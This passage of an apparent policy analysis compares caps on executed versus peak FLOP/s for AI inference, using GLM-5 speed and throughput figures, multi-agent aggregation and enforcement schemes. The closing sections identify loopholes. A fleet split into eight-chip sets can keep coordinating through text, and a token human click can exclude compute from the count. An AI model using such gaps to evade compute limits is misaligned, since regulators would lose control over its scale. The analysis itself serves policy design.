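Both numbers depend on further choices, such as the use of speculative decoding, which TileRT almost certainly used. If a pass checks four tokens and yields 3.2, each generated token takes 25 percent more FLOP, and about 2 million streams fit. *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes tests in which four speculative steps yielded an average of 2.76 tokens per pass. If that means checking five tokens per pass, only 1.4 million streams fit.

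Reading input lowers the executed count much more. Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions averaged about 13 new input tokens for each token written. With that mix, an agent writing at 494 tokens per second would average more than 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s while active, and about 190,000 such agents would fit under the cap. Time spent waiting for tools would raise the number of agents that fit.

Padding can also inflate the count. In one layer, Siavashi and colleagues found that a chip's counters recorded about 60 times as much arithmetic as the useful work. A regulator who relied on such counters might allow only about 40,000 streams instead of 2.5 million. Under the causal definition, padding should not count because its results cannot change the output.

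If the cap counts peak FLOP per second, the number of identical boards it allows depends on the precision and sparsity assumed in their rating. The 16-bit standard that Aguirre suggests would halve each board's 8-bit rating and allow about 5,600 boards. The dense 4-bit rating is twice the 8-bit one and would allow 1,400, while the sparse 4-bit rating would allow 700.

An operator running every stream at maximum speed would probably run out of machines long before reaching the executed cap. At one stream per eight chips, 2.5 million streams need 20 million B200s. NVIDIA lists a maximum power use of about 14.3 kilowatts for its eight-B200 server, so the servers alone could draw up to 36 gigawatts. The 2,800 servers allowed by the peak count would draw up to 40 megawatts.

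### How far each cap must fall to slow one stream

A cap on executed FLOP/s starts to slow a single GLM-5 stream at about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 5 × 10¹³ with speculative decoding. Both thresholds are at least 2 million times lower than Aguirre's limit. Below them, the stream's maximum speed in tokens per second is the permitted FLOP/s divided by the FLOP per token. A model with a tenth as many active parameters could generate tokens ten times as fast under the same cap, if the hardware could keep up.

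A cap on total peak FLOP/s limits how many chips an operator can use. It starts to matter when the operator can no longer assemble the fastest configuration. For the TileRT system, that happens below 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is about 1/2,800 of Aguirre's limit. With each chip given up, the operator also loses that chip's memory bandwidth.

The cap also limits memory, because it limits how many chips the operator can use. Each of the eight B200s has 180 gigabytes, for a total of 1,440. GLM-5's weights take up 744 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the model needs at least five chips, which have a combined peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Under a lower cap, the operator would have to compress the weights further, keep some of them in slower memory, or use different chips.

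The next table uses Erdil's latency formula to compare the two kinds of cap over a wider range. His fastest arrangement for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits uses 26 H100s. The peak column gives the speed on as many H100s as the cap allows, up to 26, and the executed column assumes the operator can use all 26.

| Cap, FLOP/s | H100s allowed by a peak cap | Tokens/s under a peak cap | Tokens/s under an executed cap |
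|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | about 100,000 | 236 | 236 |
| 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 26 | 236 | 236 |
| 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | 8 | 156 | 236 |
| 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 4 | 90 | 236 |
| 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | 47 | 236 |
| 3.3 × 10¹³ | 0 | – | 236 |
| 10¹³ | 0 | – | 71 |
| 10¹² | 0 | – | 7 |

Lowering the peak cap slows the stream gradually at first, because a smaller group of chips spends less time communicating. Going from 26 chips to eight cuts bandwidth by 69 percent but speed by only 34 percent. The executed cap has to fall to about 10¹² FLOP/s to slow this model to human pace.

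Larger models need more chips to run at their fastest, so a peak cap affects them sooner. By Erdil's formula, a GPT-4-like model runs fastest on 173 H100s, which have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is about a sixth of Aguirre's proposed reporting threshold of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A developer could run 27 GLM-5 streams at 494 tokens per second on separate sets of B200s without reaching that threshold.

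The threshold for a peak cap also depends on the chip. The eight H20s that ran one stream at 271 tokens per second have a combined 8-bit peak of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Aguirre's limit would allow about 42,000 such servers but only 2,800 sets of eight B200s, so a tight peak cap would favour chips like the H20.

If the law instead limits the FLOP/s of each chip, the operator can keep all its chips and their bandwidth. An ideal stream on B200s with 8-bit weights slows only when the limit falls below 16 TFLOP/s per chip, a 281-fold cut from the 8-bit peak of 4,500 TFLOP/s. Operators could also offset a per-chip limit by adding chips, which a cap on total FLOP/s would prevent.

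Keep the Future Human suggests enforcing a speed limit with allow-listed connections, which would in effect limit the number of chips in a group. Eight B200s are enough to run this stream at 494 tokens per second, so a list that allowed groups of hundreds or thousands of chips would mainly hold back training and very large systems. To slow the stream, the list would have to limit groups to fewer than eight chips.

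### What speed costs in throughput

A peak cap at Aguirre's level doesn't slow a single stream, but it leaves the operator with a fixed number of chips and a choice between many slow streams and a few fast ones. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per chip. The configuration was most likely GLM-5 with short prompts, because the top speed nearly matches the 256 tokens per second they report for the best conventional engine on that test.

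A tenfold gain in speed therefore reduced throughput by 97 percent. The number of streams per chip fell more, about 300-fold, because each remaining stream also took a larger share of the tokens. The 22,200 B200s that fit under a peak cap of 10²⁰ would, at these rates, produce about 131 million tokens per second at the slow end and 4.4 million at the fast end.

Speed would take much less extra chip time in the simplest version of Erdil's model, which has dense weights and unlimited network bandwidth. The fastest arrangement would still run a full batch of b* streams and use only about three times as much chip time per token as the most efficient one. Erdil calls this unrealistic. Chips can read the weights once for all streams, but the data they must exchange grows with the batch. Fast systems therefore run small batches and leave most of their arithmetic capacity idle. In a mixture-of-experts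 model such as GLM-5, extra streams also require more experts.

SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* gives several points between these extremes, for prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The next table adds Shan and colleagues' TileRT result for the same prompt and answer lengths. The throughput figures appear to count both input and output tokens, so the calculation treats one token in nine as output. It assumes 80 billion FLOP per input or output token, and 8-bit peak rates.

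| Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s per chip | Share of peak used | Streams under 10²⁰ peak FLOP/s | Streams under 10²⁰ executed FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,641 | 6.5% | 300,000 | 4.6 million |
| 50 | 2,792 | 5.0% | 138,000 | 2.8 million |
| 75 | 2,054 | 3.7% | 68,000 | 1.9 million |
| 100 | 1,527 | 2.7% | 38,000 | 1.4 million |
| 340 (TileRT) | 160 | 0.3% | 1,200 | 410,000 |

Under a cap on executed FLOP, a fast token takes about as many FLOP as a slow one, so doubling the speed halves the number of streams and leaves total output unchanged. Under a cap on peak FLOP, going from 30 to 340 tokens per second cuts the number of streams about 250-fold, because that cap also counts idle arithmetic capacity. TileRT's low throughput probably reflects a second server that processes the prompts. If so, the earlier figure of 2,800 streams, which counted only the chips that generate tokens, would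 be about twice what an operator could run.

The cost per token rises steeply at high user speeds. On B200s, raising the speed from 30 to 100 tokens per second increases SemiAnalysis' estimated cost from $0.13 to $0.31 per million tokens. On the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on GB200 NVL72* reports 2,865 tokens per second per chip at a user speed of 75 tokens per second, but only 339 at 150. The cost rises from $0.18 to $1.52 per million tokens. These are the best configurations measured so far, and better software could flatten the curve. The rack's measured throughput is lower at a user speed of 50 than at 75, which suggests that some speeds have been tuned less well than others.

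A peak cap could therefore discourage fast agents without forbidding them. The lost throughput would matter most to a company that sells tokens to many customers. A developer who wants a few hundred agents to do research as fast as possible has little use for that throughput and could ignore the loss.

### Whose computation counts

A commercial node may run dozens of streams for unrelated customers. One customer's tokens don't normally affect another's answer, so under the causal definition only its own stream's share of the work counts toward each output. Measuring the whole cluster adds up the work for all customers. In the table above, eight B200s run about 108 streams at once at 30 tokens per second each. The chips' combined peak is about 15,000 times the rate at which each stream executes FLOP while writing.

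It can be hard to prove that outputs are independent, even within a batch. Rounding can make an output vary with the batch size, and under Oncescu and colleagues' routing method, one customer's request can change which experts process another's. Aguirre's definition, read literally, would then count both customers' computation for both outputs. A regulator would presumably want to exclude such incidental effects, but the appendix has no exception for them.

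When agents exchange information, the definition adds their computation together, whether they share a chip or run in different countries. If a main agent uses a subagent's report, for example, a change in the subagent's work could change the main agent's answer, so the computation of both counts. This fits Aguirre's concern about groups of AI systems that work together, which a separate limit on each stream would miss.

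Such groups are already common in coding, with subagents in 44 percent of the sessions in SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. A main agent and ten subagents, each running GLM-5 at 494 tokens per second, together use about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, less than 1/200,000 of the cap. A project using all 2.5 million streams would only just reach the cap.

If the rate is defined as the change in output compute divided by the interval, it can spike when subagents report back. Suppose the ten subagents work for an hour and a half while the main agent carries on writing. The main agent then reads their reports and writes its next token 20 milliseconds later, which adds about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to its causal graph at once. The calculated rate is slightly more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, although the eleven agents together never exceeded 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A workable rule would need to average over a longer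 period or count computation when it happens.

Human involvement also changes the total. According to the appendix, when people train several models and discard some using human judgment, the discarded trials do not count. If the same principle applied to inference, all 64 attempts at a problem would count if another model picked the best one, but perhaps only the chosen attempt would count if a person did. This would give developers a reason to keep people involved and to present a quick human click as a significant decision.

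### Measuring and enforcing the count

The argument for counting executed FLOP is that it measures the work behind an output. Idle chips and unrelated customers don't add to the count, so a provider can grow without the law treating any of its systems as more powerful. Counting executed FLOP also treats old and new chips alike, whereas under a cap on peak FLOP/s, fewer chips fit as they get faster. According to NVIDIA, a board of eight Rubin chips has a dense 8-bit peak of 140 PFLOP/s, so about 700 boards fit under 10²⁰ FLOP/s, compared with 2,800 boards of B200s.

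A regulator can't check executed FLOP by inspecting hardware. Someone has to meter the work, separate it by stream and trace which outputs became inputs elsewhere. Keep the Future Human proposes starting with quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually requiring cryptographically attested totals of FLOP and FLOP/s with every output. An agent that received text from another company's model could then add the attached figures to its own. The scheme would not cover text from models outside it, or text that someone had copied without its label.

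Peak FLOP/s is much easier to verify, because it depends only on which chips a cluster contains. It is also an upper bound on executed FLOP/s, so a developer who keeps a cluster's peak below the limit also complies with the executed count, provided none of the cluster's input comes from AI systems elsewhere. But the bound is extremely loose for decoding. A cap on peak FLOP/s could force a provider with more than 22,200 B200s to break up its fleet even if no single answer depends on more than a few chips.

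Whether the cap counts executed FLOP or peak capacity also affects liability. Keep The Future Human would let developers avoid strict liability, under which they pay for harm even without fault, if their models stay below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. They would have to supply credible estimates of their maximum inference rate. At a threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a developer could run about 250,000 of the fast GLM-5 streams in a single coordinated system and still qualify if it reported executed FLOP, but only about 280 if it reported peak capacity.

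A limit on each chip is the easiest to enforce at the point of sale, and the manufacturer can build it into the hardware. It requires no judgment about who shares a batch or which agents cooperate. But it doesn't limit how many chips can work on an output, so it can't cap a group of agents' total FLOP per second.

The peak count has a similar weakness if the law defines a cluster by its high-speed links, as Aguirre's example does for verification. Splitting a large fleet into sets of eight chips would barely slow TileRT-style decoding, because each stream already runs on one set. The agents could still work together, since they exchange text rather than weights or partial results. An agent writing 494 tokens per second, at roughly four bytes per token, produces about 2 kilobytes per second, and an ordinary internet connection can carry that for thousands of agents. The causal definition would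 count all these clusters as one system, but to apply it, a regulator would have to know that the agents were exchanging messages.
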